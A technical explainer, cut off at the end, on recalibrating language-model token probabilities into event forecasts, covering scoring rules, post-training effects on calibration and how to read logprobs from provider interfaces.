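# Turning a language model's token probabilities into calibrated forecasts

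## What is corrected, and how a correction is judged

A large language model can forecast events by giving probabilities for questions such as "Will OpenAI file for an initial public offering before March 15, 2026?" Once the date has passed, the probability can be compared with what happened. Over many questions, this comparison often reveals a pattern of error. For example, events that the model gives an 80% probability might happen only 70% of the time. Recalibration adjusts the probabilities after the model has produced them to remove that pattern, without changing the model itself. The usual method of breaking forecast errors into components has a long history in weather forecasting (Resin, 2026, *Calibration in Context*), and interest in related measures has surged among machine learning researchers.

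### From token logits to a forecast

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before choosing each token, the model computes a raw score, the token logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a model is asked for a one-word answer to the question about OpenAI, which the forecasting platform Metaculus put to AI systems in a tournament in spring 2026. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the scores for the first token are 4.0 for "No", 3.0 for "Yes", 1.5 for "The" and 0.5 for "It", and that all the others are too low to matter.

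The softmax function turns these scores into token probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the total, which makes them sum to one:

probability of token i = e^(logit of i) / (sum of e^(logit of j) over all tokens j)

| Token | Token logit | e^logit | Token probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 4.0 | 54.60 | 67.6% | −0.39 |
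| Yes | 3.0 | 20.09 | 24.9% | −1.39 |
| The | 1.5 | 4.48 | 5.5% | −2.89 |
| It | 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.0% | −3.89 |

The last column holds the natural logarithm of the token probability, which is how programming interfaces report it. When *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) appeared, OpenAI and DeepSeek reported it for only the 20 most probable tokens. Each token's probability also depends on all the text before it, so rewording the question or adding a news article changes the probabilities.

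In the example, 7.5% of the probability went to words that answer neither way. Dropping them and rescaling "Yes" and "No" to sum to one gives an answer probability of 24.9 / (24.9 + 67.6), or 26.9%, which can serve as a forecast.

The other candidate is a written probability, which the model states in its text. Metaculus's prompt for its own bots has the model write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario each for No and Yes, then finish with "Probability: ZZ%". On the OpenAI question, a model might well write 15% while its answer probability was 26.9%, because nothing in the calculation requires the two numbers to match. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities can be accurate when its written ones are not, or the other way round.

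Written probabilities have their own quirks. When the blogger dynomight asked GPT-4 for forecasts in *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023), the prompt included the instruction "If for some reason you can't answer, pick the base rate", meaning the usual frequency of such events. With that instruction, GPT-4 gave 50% for a question whose entire text was "stonk". The same sentence is in the prompt of *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026). A written number is also a string of tokens, so when a model writes "95", it also assigns probabilities to other digits it could have written. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) averages over those alternatives to get a finer-grained figure than the written one.

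### Log-odds

Most corrections adjust the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), rather than the probability p. Adding to or multiplying a probability can push it below 0 or above 1, but log-odds can be any real number. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |
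| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

The log-odds scale stretches differences between probabilities near 0% and 100%. Moving from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while moving from 89% to 99%, also ten percentage points, adds 2.50.

Log-odds are also easy to compute from softmax outputs, because the log-odds of the answer probability equal the token logit of "Yes" minus the token logit of "No". The softmax total cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities, which leaves e^3.0 / e^4.0. The logarithm of that ratio is 3.0 − 4.0 = −1.0, which converts back to 26.9%. A logit adjustment, the main correction in use, multiplies the log-odds by a slope, adds an intercept, and converts the result back to a probability.

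### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance should happen. Checking this takes many questions whose outcomes are known. dynomight used 5,000 from the prediction-market site Manifold, sorted GPT-4's forecasts into bins five percentage points wide, and counted how often the events in each bin occurred. Events that GPT-4 put at about 20% happened 35–40% of the time, and events that it put at about 80% happened 60–75% of the time. GPT-4 was overconfident, since its forecasts were too far from 50% at both ends. The result dates from 2023 and newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, but it is a clear example of miscalibration. Calibration also varied by topic, from good on sports to very bad on people's private plans, though the curves were noisy because the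 forecasts were split into 320 bins across all topics, with only about 16 in the average bin.

Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. dynomight gives the example of two people predicting flips of a fair coin. One always says 50%, while the other always says 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second would help someone placing a bet. Only the second person's forecasts have resolution, the degree to which forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

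A good score has to reward both. The most common one in this field is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. If an event has a true chance p, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). This is smallest when f equals p, so a forecaster does best by reporting the true chance. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not strictly proper. Its expected value is p + f(1 − 2p), a straight line in f, so the best forecast is 0% whenever p is below one half and 100% whenever it is above, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*.

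The log score, also strictly proper, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Here too lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.69. Five invented forecasts show how the two behave:

| Question | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| B | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| C | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.11 |
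| D | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| E | 90% | No | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| Mean | | | 0.182 | 0.592 |

Question E accounts for most of the penalty under either score, but the log score rises much faster as a miss becomes more extreme. Had the forecast for E been 99%, its Brier score would have risen by about a fifth, to 0.98, while its log score would have doubled to 4.61. At 100% the log score is infinite, and no number of good forecasts on other questions can offset it. Anyone who plans to push forecasts away from 50% should therefore monitor the log score.

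### What a correction can and cannot repair

The Brier score splits into parts that correspond to the two virtues:

Brier score = calibration part − resolution part + uncertainty

The uncertainty part depends only on the questions. Two of the five events happened, a base rate of 40%, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240, the score a forecaster would get by saying 40% every time. The other two parts group the questions by forecast. Neither of the 20% events happened, a gap of 20 points between forecast and frequency. Two of the three 90% events happened, a gap of about 23 points. Squaring those gaps and averaging over the five questions gives a calibration part of 0.049, where zero is perfect. The resolution part compares each group's frequency (0% and 67%) with the overall 40%. Squaring and averaging those differences in the same way gives 0.107, where higher is better. Calibration minus resolution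 plus uncertainty is 0.049 − 0.107 + 0.240 = 0.182, which matches the overall score.

A correction with a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of −1.02 turns 20% into 10% and 90% into 70%. This lowers the Brier score from 0.182 to 0.138. All of the improvement comes from the calibration part, which falls to 0.005. The resolution part did not change, and could not have, because the correction uses only the original forecast. Questions C, D and E all had forecasts of 90%, so they all get 70%, even though only two of them happened. Even the best possible forecasts for the two groups, 0% and 67%, would lower the score only to 0.133. Lowering it further would require something that distinguishes E from C and D, such as a news report or a better model.

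*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives the general result that correcting a forecast after the fact can improve only the calibration part of its score, because the correction cannot recover information the forecaster lost in producing the forecast. A strictly increasing correction also keeps different forecasts distinct and preserves the ranking of the questions. A logit adjustment with a positive slope is one example.

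Corrections that do merge forecasts can reduce resolution. In the extreme case, replacing all five forecasts with the base rate of 40% makes calibration perfect but worsens the Brier score from 0.182 to 0.240. Resin's case study of image classifiers includes cases where calibration improved but overall predictive performance declined drastically. A reader who looked only at the calibration error would have missed the decline. A correction should therefore be judged by the full Brier score or log score, while the calibration part helps show where the change came from.

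Real forecasts rarely repeat, so the split is usually computed by putting neighbouring forecasts, such as 71% and 74%, into one bin. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that the sum is then exact only if each forecast is replaced by its bin's average, which generally changes the score. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) avoids bins by fitting isotonic regression, the never-decreasing curve from forecasts to probabilities that best matches the outcomes. The calibration part is the amount by which the Brier score falls when the curve's values replace the forecasts, and the resolution part is how much lower the curve's score is than the score from always forecasting the base rate. The fit uses only the order of the forecasts, so any strictly increasing correction leaves the curve's value for each question, and therefore the resolution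 part, unchanged.

However, such a fit is made using the answers, so on a small sample it looks better than any correction chosen in advance could. In the five-question example, it would change every 20% forecast to 0% based on two questions, and the log score would be infinite the first time such an event happened.

Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, note that splitting the Brier score this way generally suits repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain or no rain, and does not extend easily to the mixture of topics and time horizons in a forecasting tournament. For example, a single calibration figure for GPT-4's sports and personal questions together would describe neither set. The uncertainty term also changes with the base rate of the questions, so Brier scores from different question sets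 are not directly comparable.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

On conventional questions, the best AI systems are now roughly as good as the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, which is well within the noise. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier geopolitical tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that some systems may largely copy market prices, citing a correlation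 of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices in its prompt. The first objection has some force, and the institute concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time. But that objection does not apply to the Metaculus result, where people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialized systems.

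These systems seem to rely mostly on written probabilities. All 65 bots that Metaculus itself ran in spring 2026 used the prompt that ends in a written percentage. The tournament's winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several news searches in parallel, has models forecast from the results and combines multiple runs. The ForecastBench leader in July, a system from the company Cassi AI, gathers forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning before producing a final number. Neither system's public description mentions the probability of a "Yes" token. In such a system, that probability would be one input alongside written forecasts, repeated runs and market prices.

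## Why the probability of a word is not the probability of an event

The answer probability of 26.9% in the OpenAI example is the rate at which the model would say "Yes" rather than "No" when its replies are sampled. Using that number as a forecast assumes that this rate matches the chance of the event. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that this assumption usually fails, and can fail even for a model with perfect knowledge of the odds. Their position paper reports no experiments, but other researchers have run relevant ones.

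### One coin, three probabilities

Wagner and Abend use the example of a coin that favours heads. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time (the figure is invented). The probability a language model should give the word "heads" depends on the task.

If the task is to continue a text in which somebody tosses a coin, the model should give "heads" a probability equal to the share of such texts that continue with "heads". That share depends on writers' habits as well as on how coins land. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that models favour "heads" even when the prompt says that the coin is fair. They also cite a finding that models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention a banana's colour when it is yellow.

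Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a model is scored only on whether it predicts the next toss correctly. The model should say "heads" every time, which makes it right 60% of the time. If it instead said "heads" at random 60% of the time and "tails" otherwise, it would be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. The ideal guesser therefore gives "heads" a token probability of 100%, even if its estimate of the coin's bias is exactly right.

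If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the task is to state the chance of heads, the right answer is "60%". Wagner and Abend call writing out a probability like this second-order prediction, because the output is itself a probability rather than an outcome. Accuracy and reporting the chance don't conflict in this task, since the most accurate answer is the chance.

A model given a prompt such as "Will OpenAI file for an initial public offering before March 15? Answer Yes or No" has to guess. A perfect guesser that put the chance of a filing at 27% would answer "No" with a token probability of 100%, because "No" is more likely to be correct.

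### The two conditions

To say when the answer probability would equal the event probability, Wagner and Abend picture the answer as coming from an agent that has a belief about the event and a rule for turning the belief into a word. The prompt makes some rules more likely than others. The probability of an answer is then a weighted average over the rules:

P("heads") = sum over rules of P(rule, given the prompt) × P(the rule produces "heads", given the belief)

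Suppose a model's belief that a coin will land heads is 60%, and it can answer by one of two rules. It can always name the likelier side, or it can name each side as often as the belief implies. If the prompt leads it to use the first rule with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, the probability of the word "heads" is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 88%. A belief of 88% and the second rule alone would produce the same number, so the belief can't be inferred from the word's probability without knowing the mixture of rules.

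An answer's probability is guaranteed to match the event's true chance if the agent has what Wagner and Abend call correct belief (its estimate equals the true chance) and faithful reporting (it samples answers in proportion to that estimate). If either condition fails, the two could still match by luck, but there is no reason to expect them to.

Correct belief is hard for any forecaster. Faithful reporting fails for a different reason, which is that some kinds of training penalize it. In pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, the training loss is the log score for each next token. Because that score is strictly proper, the model does best by matching the frequencies in the text. Much post-training instead rewards individual answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model says "Yes" with probability q to a question whose true chance is p. Its expected reward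 is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

Like the expected absolute error, this is a straight line in q, so the best q is 100% or 0%, whichever favours the likelier answer. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which keeps q short of the extremes, but training always pushes q away from 50%.

Researchers have often found that post-trained models' token probabilities exceed the models' accuracy, and have called this a calibration failure. Wagner and Abend call that description a "category error" because a guesser's output distribution isn't meant to equal its chance of being right.

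### Calibration before and after post-training

If the argument is correct, pretrained models should have accurate probabilities for words, and post-training that rewards single answers should make those probabilities less accurate. The evidence supports both predictions fairly well.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tested how well 45 public models from four families, with 7 million to 73 billion parameters, predicted the next words of 96 passages of recent web text. At each position, they adjusted the log-odds of the most probable token with a slope and an intercept, then rescaled the other tokens' probabilities so that the total stayed at 1. They fitted the slope and intercept on half the passages, scored the result on the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped. If the models had been generally overconfident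 or underconfident, this correction could have clearly improved their scores. The largest improvement in the log score was 0.044%, and one model's score got slightly worse. In the 23 Pythia and Qwen models, the average gap between the top token's probability and how often it was right was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that small gains do not prove that no error remains, but their more flexible corrections also improved the score by less than 0.34%.

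These probabilities need almost no correction as forecasts of the next word in a web page. But predicting the next word is different from forecasting events, and even from answering questions, where many wordings can express the same answer.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are calibrated over the meanings of their answers. They gave models trivia, factual and mathematical questions, each preceded by five worked examples, and drew 50 answers to each question. They then grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence that its most common answer was right. Across more than 650 evaluations, models that had only been pretrained, including those with under a billion parameters, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered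 directly.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this pattern by considering a model that is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its training loss, and pretraining would probably have made such an easy improvement already. This explanation requires the model to have some internal estimate of how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first word. They therefore expected step-by-step reasoning to break the pattern, because a model cannot predict the result of a calculation it has not done yet. This happened on mathematical questions, where pretrained models that reasoned first became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up too small a share of the 50 answers.

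Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The cleanest comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and a version trained to imitate example responses were both better calibrated than the third, which was also trained with direct preference optimization, a method that makes a model favour the responses that raters prefer. Imitation uses the same strictly proper loss as pretraining, while preference optimization does not. In an earlier and better-known case, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed good calibration on multiple-choice questions in the pretrained model and much worse calibration after post-training.

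This supports Wagner and Abend on the effect of rewarding answers. It fits less well with their suggestion that phrasing a prompt as a question already directs a model towards guessing, since Nakkiran and colleagues' pretrained models received questions and stayed calibrated. The models probably stayed calibrated because people who write down the answer to a trivia question mostly know it. Wagner and Abend allow that word and event probabilities coincide when the writer has seen the outcome and reliably reports it. But nobody can report the outcome of an event before it happens, so text about an open forecasting question consists of predictions, plans and rumours. Good calibration on trivia is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on forecasts.

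### Dice, cards and marbles

Games of chance are a useful test because the right probability is known exactly, so a wrong answer can't be blamed on missing information. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek ten such tasks, with five samples per task. They then repeated the tasks with the word "fair", "randomly" or "uniformly at random" in the prompt. The table shows the average token probability of the models' answers to three of the tasks.

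| Task | Correct probability | GPT-4.1, plain prompt | GPT-4.1, fair or random | DeepSeek, plain prompt | DeepSeek, fair or random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 50% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Roll a six-sided die | 16.7% | 96% | 92% | 30% | 59% |
| Pick a playing card | 1.9% | 40% | 13% | 60% | 99% |

Both models output "heads" and "4" every time, yet both could describe the correct distributions when the conversation turned to the odds. Five samples per prompt is very few, and one of DeepSeek's figures looks odd because, at an average probability of 30%, five rolls of "4" in a row would happen at most once in about 400 attempts. The GPT-4.1 results for the coin and the die are still clear enough.

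The dice results show that the token probability of "4" is not the chance of rolling a 4, but they do not show that the model guesses badly. Every face of a fair die is equally likely, so a model that always guesses "4" is right as often as one that varies its answers.

Experiments with unequal odds are more informative. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) described a bag of marbles and had models continue a sentence about the colour that somebody drew. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red, GPT-4o gave "red" 99.7%, when the correct figure was 50.2%. They tested twelve models on 165,000 marble problems and smaller sets of word problems and random-number problems. They told the post-trained models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text, but these models still did poorly. A fixed rule that gave 70% to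 the more numerous colour beat every model.

Wagner and Abend would predict much of this concentration. Lovering and colleagues found that post-trained models spread their probability far less than their pretrained versions did. (The comparison is imperfect, because on the marble problems the pretrained models put only about 30–54% of their probability on either colour.) But the argument does not explain which colour received the probability, because the order and identity of the words could override the numbers. When a prompt named purple first and white second, GPT-4o mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 versions of the problem, although half of them had more white marbles. An ideal guesser would never choose purple in that half. When white came first, the model tended to choose the more numerous colour.

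Wagner and Abend are right that a high token probability may come from sensible guessing, but a category error explains only part of miscalibration. Some of it is ordinary bias, such as a preference for whichever word comes first. The difference affects what one can repair, because sensible guessing at least points to the more likely outcome, while a preference based on word order contains no information about the event.

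### What a fitted correction needs

The best reply to Wagner and Abend is that a forecaster can use the token probability without treating it as an estimate of the chance. Someone with good weather records can get a probability of rain from a barometer reading by looking up how often rain followed similar readings. With a language model, one can collect the answer probabilities for a few hundred resolved questions, see how often the events happened at each level, and use those frequencies for new questions. This works even without faithful reporting, as long as the answer probability tends to be higher for events that happen than for events that do not.

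Training a model for accuracy can damage its resolution as well as its calibration. In an extreme example, three equally common kinds of question have true chances of "Yes" of 60%, 75% and 90%, and a model that always gives the likelier answer a token probability of 100% answers "Yes" to all of them. Used as forecasts, those probabilities have a Brier score of 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. A correction fitted to outcomes would turn every 100% into 75%, which improves the score to 0.1875. Reporting the three true chances would have scored 0.1725. The remaining gap is lost resolution, which no correction can restore because the token probability is the same for all three kinds of question.

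Real post-training stops short of that extreme, and a short calculation suggests that what it does to the log-odds may be close to what a slope can undo. Suppose the pretrained model's answer probability equals the true chance p, and post-training maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for drift. If the penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, the best answer probability q satisfies

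log-odds of q = log-odds of p + (2p − 1)/β

When p is near 50%, the added term is roughly proportional to the log-odds of p, so post-training nearly multiplies the log-odds by a constant. The next table uses β = 0.25 and then applies a slope of 0.35 with no intercept.

| True chance | Answer probability after post-training | After a slope of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76.9% | 60.4% |
| 75% | 95.7% | 74.7% |
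| 90% | 99.5% | 86.9% |

The correction works well in the middle and less well at the end. This model of training on yes-or-no questions is idealized, and real post-training mixes many kinds of reward, so it shows only that a slope below 1 is reasonable to try. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reports that a single temperature, which is a correction of this kind, removed much of one post-trained model's miscalibration.

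Broader evidence that the information survives comes from *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, in which Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 post-trained models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with two wordings of the prompt. The token probabilities were consistently too high. But a randomly chosen right answer had a higher token probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 85.5% of the time for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, and 51.8% of the time for Falcon 7B, the least accurate, compared with 50% by chance. Across the 14 models, this figure rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), while calibration error had no clear relation to accuracy. Plaut and colleagues conclude that post-training distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, and a question with a fixed answer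 is easier to check than a forecast, but the finding still supports the reply. It also suggests that better models have more to gain from a correction, because their token probabilities are more informative but not clearly better calibrated.

In the full paper, Wagner and Abend describe written probabilities as the sound method "without dedicated training of a separate probability estimator". That exception allows for fitting a slope and intercept to outcomes, which amounts to training a very small separate estimator. In the abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning, headed *Position*, they drop the exception and call written probabilities "the only theoretically sound method", which is harder to defend. They also argue that removing a bias such as the lean towards "heads" would require changing the training data or the loss. Removing it from the model would require that,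 but an intercept can cancel an average lean in the forecasts without changing the model.

Written probabilities also need to be checked against outcomes. Asking for one removes the need for faithful reporting, but the model's beliefs must still be correct, and Wagner and Abend concede that written probabilities are often poorly calibrated too. They prefer them because ordinary post-training could improve them, for example by using a strictly proper score to reward the model for the number it writes.

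### When prompts, models or questions change

A fitted correction records how often events happened at a given answer probability, for one prompt, one model and one set of questions. Wagner and Abend's argument explains why we shouldn't expect that record to hold for others. The answer probability is only an indicator of an event's chance, not a measurement of it, so how often events happen at a given answer probability can differ when the prompt, model or questions change.

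A fitted correction cannot separate answers to which the model assigned the same confidence. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini returned a confidence of exactly 100% on 45.7% of the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. The correction still brought the average calibration error below 5% on most of the benchmarks, but it had to give nearly half of GPT-4o mini's MMLU answers the same corrected probability.

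Changes of prompt are the easiest to overlook. In a made-up example, naming "Yes" before "No" adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "Yes", and naming it second subtracts 0.5. A correction fitted with "Yes" first would have an intercept of −0.5, which removes the effect. If someone later reverses the order, the intercept subtracts another 0.5 from log-odds that are already 0.5 too low, and an event with an even chance gets a forecast of 27%. The order effects in the marble experiments were much larger. They also depended on which words the prompt used, so a single intercept would not have removed them even with the order fixed. Wording also mattered in the card task, where adding "uniformly at random" moved DeepSeek's probability from 60% to 99% and GPT-4.1's from 40% to 13%, although the deck was the same.

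Changing the model can matter as much. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that answers to medical licensing questions to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. Answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. At that probability, a correction with no intercept needs a slope of about 0.81 for GPT-4 and about 0.06 for GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, but any update can change what the probabilities mean, even if it changes only the post-training, as the three versions of Mistral-7B show. Anyone using a correction therefore has to refit it, or at least test it again, for each new version.

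Changes in the questions are harder to guard against, because a forecaster always fits on past questions and forecasts new ones. Suppose that, at an answer probability of 80%, sports events happen 80% of the time and people's private plans work out 60% of the time. A correction fitted to equal numbers of each would turn 80% into 70%, which is right on average but wrong for both topics. If the next batch contains only private plans, every such forecast will be ten points too high. This is a failure of correct belief, since the model has worse evidence about private plans than about sports, and the answer probability alone doesn't show which topic the question came from. The medical benchmark MedMCQA shows a mild form of the problem. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* reports an average calibration error of 7.4% on it even after correction, the highest of the benchmarks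 tested.

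## Reading a raw probability from the model's answer

Forecasters need to read answer probabilities from the model in the same way for every question before correcting them. The arithmetic is short, but most of the difficulty comes from answers that a model can word in several ways and from interfaces that no longer return token probabilities.

### From a list of tokens to an answer probability

The prompt should keep the model from writing anything before its answer. For a chat model, an instruction such as "Answer with one word, Yes or No" is usually enough. People who run a model themselves can also begin the answer for it. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025), which presents a benchmark of Metaculus questions, ended its prompts with an opening quotation mark, after which "Yes" or "No" is almost the only sensible continuation.

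Suppose a model gets the OpenAI question with the one-word instruction, and the interface returns the ten most probable first tokens. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Token | Logprob | Token probability | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | −0.78 | 46% | No |
| "Yes" | −1.43 | 24% | Yes |
| "no" | −2.41 | 9% | No |
| "NO" | −2.81 | 6% | No |
| "Un" | −3.22 | 4% | Neither |
| "yes" | −3.51 | 3% | Yes |
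| " No" (with a leading space) | −3.69 | 2.5% | No |
| "The" | −3.91 | 2% | Neither |
| " Yes" (with a leading space) | −4.61 | 1% | Yes |
| "YES" | −5.30 | 0.5% | Yes |

The next step is to add up the probabilities of each answer's spellings. Adding their logprobs instead would multiply the probabilities. The four spellings of "Yes" total 28.5% and the four of "No" total 63.5%. The remaining 8% is on neither answer, with 6% on "Un" and "The" and 2% on tokens outside the list. Rescaling the two totals gives an answer probability of 28.5 / (28.5 + 63.5), or 31.0%. Using only the rows for "Yes" and "No" would have given 34.3%, because this model puts a larger share of the "No" total than of the "Yes" total on other spellings.

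The 8% is worth recording next to the forecast, which would be 28.5% if all of the 8% belonged to "No" and 36.5% if all of it belonged to "Yes". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that stray probability can't change the top answer if it is smaller than the gap between the top two. The gap in the example is 35 points, so "No" would stay the top answer. Knowing the top answer is enough on an exam, but a forecaster also needs the probability.

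A large share of probability on answers other than "Yes" and "No" is a sign that the prompt has failed and needs rewording. If "Yes" has 0.5% and "No" has 0.2%, rescaling the two to sum to 100% gives "Yes" 71%, the same forecast as if the model had put 71% on "Yes" and 29% on "No". But the model was almost certain to write something else, perhaps a refusal.

### Rival wordings and longer answers

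Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) note in *Surface Form Competition* that a language model divides its probability among all possible strings, including different names for the same thing. The spellings of "No" are a mild case of this problem. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" got the higher probability, because hardly anyone writes "U.S. of A."

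*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* measures the size of this competition as

competition = sum over answers of (probability of all wordings − probability of the listed wording)

In the table, listing only "Yes" and "No" misses 4.5 + 17.5 = 22 percentage points of probability on other spellings of the same words. The token "Un" may add to this total. If it always continued as "Unlikely", it would count as "No" and lower the forecast from 31.0% to 29.7%. Letting the model write a few more tokens after "Un" shows whether it continues that way.

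Holtzman and colleagues proposed correcting for rare wordings by dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a short stub that left out the question, such as "the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%. It helped much less on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where accuracy changed by −5.0, 0, −0.8 and +1.5 points for the four sizes of GPT-3, from smallest to largest. That makes sense, since "yes" and "no" are both common words with few synonyms. With a fixed pair of answer words and a fixed stub, the division shifts every question's log-odds by the same amount, which is equivalent to adding an intercept chosen without looking at outcomes.

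Answers of several tokens bring a further difficulty. The probability of such an answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × ...

Suppose a forecaster compares the probabilities of "OpenAI will file" and "OpenAI will not file". After "OpenAI will", the model gives "file" 30% and "not" 40%, and after "not" it gives "file" 50%. The positive ending has a probability of 30% and the negative one 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so rescaling gives a 60% chance of a filing, even though the model was more likely to write "not" than "file". The negative ending is less probable because it needs an extra token, and half the probability of "not" goes to other phrases, such as "not go public".

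A common fix is to average the logprobs over the tokens, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Applied to the words that differ, it gives 30% for "file" and 45% for "not file", which lowers the forecast from 60% to 40%. Neither forecast is clearly right, and a geometric mean isn't the probability of any text. Using one-word answers avoids having to choose between the two methods.

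In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) recommend a small fixed set of answers because synonyms would otherwise make the model look less certain than it is.

### What the main providers return in late 2026

The strongest commercial models mostly don't give users access to token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". That setting is available on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A forecaster who wants token probabilities from this family therefore has to use a weaker model with reasoning turned off.

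Even a supported request may fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers tested several GPT-5 models with reasoning off. They could usually get the logprob of the chosen token, but asking for two or more alternatives often produced a server error. A forecast needs those alternatives because if the model writes "No" with a probability of 46%, "Yes" could have any probability up to 54%. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting an empty list whenever the reply was forced into a fixed JSON format, which would otherwise be a natural way to get a one-word answer.

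Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to calling Claude with software written for OpenAI's models, says that Claude's interface ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves the field empty. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's forum, J_Kvt reported that logprobs worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the newer models, and was told that this was intended for all 3.X models. xAI's Grok accepts the request but returns no logprobs. Models with downloadable weights are the main exception, because anyone who runs one can read every token logit.

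Interfaces that return a list of token probabilities usually stop at 20 tokens, so "Yes" may be missing. Its probability can't be higher than the lowest one listed. If the lowest is 0.1% and "No" has 99%, the log-odds of "Yes" are at most −6.9. Entering a probability of zero would make the log-odds minus infinity, which no slope or intercept can change. A workable rule is to enter the upper limit and mark the forecast as based on a limit.

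### Counting repeated answers

If an interface returns only text, one can ask the same question many times and count the replies. When k of n replies are "Yes", k/n estimates the answer probability. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in this estimate, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

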